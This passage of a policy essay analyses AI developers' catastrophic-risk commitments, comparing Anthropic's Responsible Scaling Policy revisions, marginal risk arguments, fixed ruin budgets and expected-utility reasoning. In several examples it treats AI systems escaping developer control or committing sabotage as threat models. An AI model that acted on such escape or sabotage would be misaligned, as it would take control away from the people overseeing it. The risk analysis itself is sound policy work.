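Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment was absolute, but it didn't set a numerical limit on risk either. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and revised it several times afterwards.

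Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends, for example, that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone, because if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

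Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on competitors. These commitments cover models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress by contributing to research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
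| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Neither | No specific commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row covers the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Then Anthropic may rely on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the danger that other systems unavoidably create. If it does so while the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what benefits it expects from continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

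This reasoning weakens a limit more when the risks overlap. Suppose five developers each have a model that could help terrorists start a pandemic, and the terrorists need only one. If the chance of ruin is 1 percent whether one model or all five are available, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, given the other four. All five may then release their models, creating a 1 percent risk that none of them counts as its own. If instead each system has an independent 1 percent chance of causing ruin by escaping its developer's control, the total risk is 4.9 percent and each system adds almost a full percentage point. A competitor's carelessness then does little to reduce the risk that a developer adds.

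GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's reports must assess overall as well as marginal risk, so readers can see when Anthropic considers the industry's total risk too high. This is useful to a regulator who can act on the total. It restrains Anthropic less, because the company must also state whether the benefits justify the risks, and it may continue if it concludes that they do. That test is closer to weighing expected utility than to limiting the chance of ruin.

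Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than its policy requires. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. A law could apply one limit to all developers, so none would fall behind the others by complying.

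### Estimating such small risks

The most serious objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can measure a 1 in 20,000 chance of ruin. It would take about 60,000 safe deployments to rule out a risk that large with 95 percent confidence, and the board plans only 20.

Expert analysis doesn't easily solve the problem, because it might be wrong. Suppose reviewers estimate that a deployment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing ruin, but think there is a 5 percent chance that they missed something and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 1 in 17,000, which is over the average allowance. More than four-fifths of that risk comes from the chance that the reviewers are wrong, which they could reduce by finding independent evidence, such as proof that a barrier would contain the harm.

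The objection applies at least as strongly to expected utility, which requires the same probability and also a value for ruin. A ban on actions that carry a credible risk of ruin avoids numbers, but deciding which risks are credible raises the same difficulty.

A limit can also work with very imprecise estimates if they are far enough above it. In the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 survey. Both figures cover all future AI progress, but even the lower one is 50 times the board's budget. A developer whose safety staff held similar views about its next few systems would know it was over the limit without a more exact estimate.

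Estimates near the limit are less trustworthy, because a developer that wants to release a system can usually find assumptions that bring the risk below the limit. Independent reviewers would help. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but it guarantees a full review only when the public version of a report on its most capable models omits important information. Until estimates improve, a budget of 0.1 percent is more useful for stopping clearly excessive risks than for approving a deployment with a risk of 1 in 21,000 and rejecting one with a risk of 1 in 19,000.

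### Where to put the cut-off

Any exact limit is also arbitrary. No argument shows that the limit should be 0.1 percent rather than 0.11 percent, and a strict limit could block a cure for cancer because its risk slightly exceeded the budget.

The choice isn't entirely free, however. The limit in the nuclear goals is based on risks that people already face, and a board could set its own limit the same way. If humanity would survive for 300,000 years on average facing only natural hazards, those hazards carry an extinction risk of about 1 in 30,000 per decade. The 0.1 percent budget is about 30 times as high, so a board that adopted it would be allowing AI to pose a much greater threat than asteroids and volcanoes combined. Someone could still argue that the benefits justify the risk, but they would have to do so openly.

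Expected utility needs no arbitrary limit on the chance of ruin, but it needs a figure for the loss from ruin, which is also arbitrary because no argument fixes it exactly. In the earlier example, the best option changed from the agents to the medical model when that loss rose above 905,000. The stronger reason to prefer expected utility is that it never rejects a deployment that is worthwhile on its own estimates, whereas a fixed limit sometimes does. Whether such rejections are acceptable depends on how far one trusts the estimates. People who stand to gain from a deployment may exaggerate its benefits, and a limit prevents those exaggerated benefits from justifying an ever larger risk.

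### Acts that carry almost no risk

Every act carries some chance of ruin. Even a new calculator app could conceivably start a chain of events that ends civilization. A rule against any chance of ruin would forbid everything, including work to prevent other disasters, so its supporters apply it only to credible paths to ruin.

This restriction needs a threshold, and small risks below it can still add up. If the board ignores any chance below 1 in a million, a thousand deployments just under that level have a combined risk of about 0.1 percent, enough to use its whole budget. A board could instead set aside a small part of the budget for risks too minor to assess one by one, and limit the number of such deployments. Anews reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Any superintelligent system would have some chance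 of escaping control, so this promise also needs a threshold, and it means little until OpenAI states one.

Deployments that reduce other risks need separate treatment. The medical model in the first example has a 0.001 percent chance of causing ruin but lowers the total chance of ruin by 0.02 percentage points. The board could credit the model with the risk it removes, because this offsets one chance of ruin against another rather than trading ruin for money, which a ruin limit forbids. But developers could abuse this credit by claiming that a dangerous system will prevent some future pandemic, so the board should demand evidence for the reduction as strong as its evidence for the risk.
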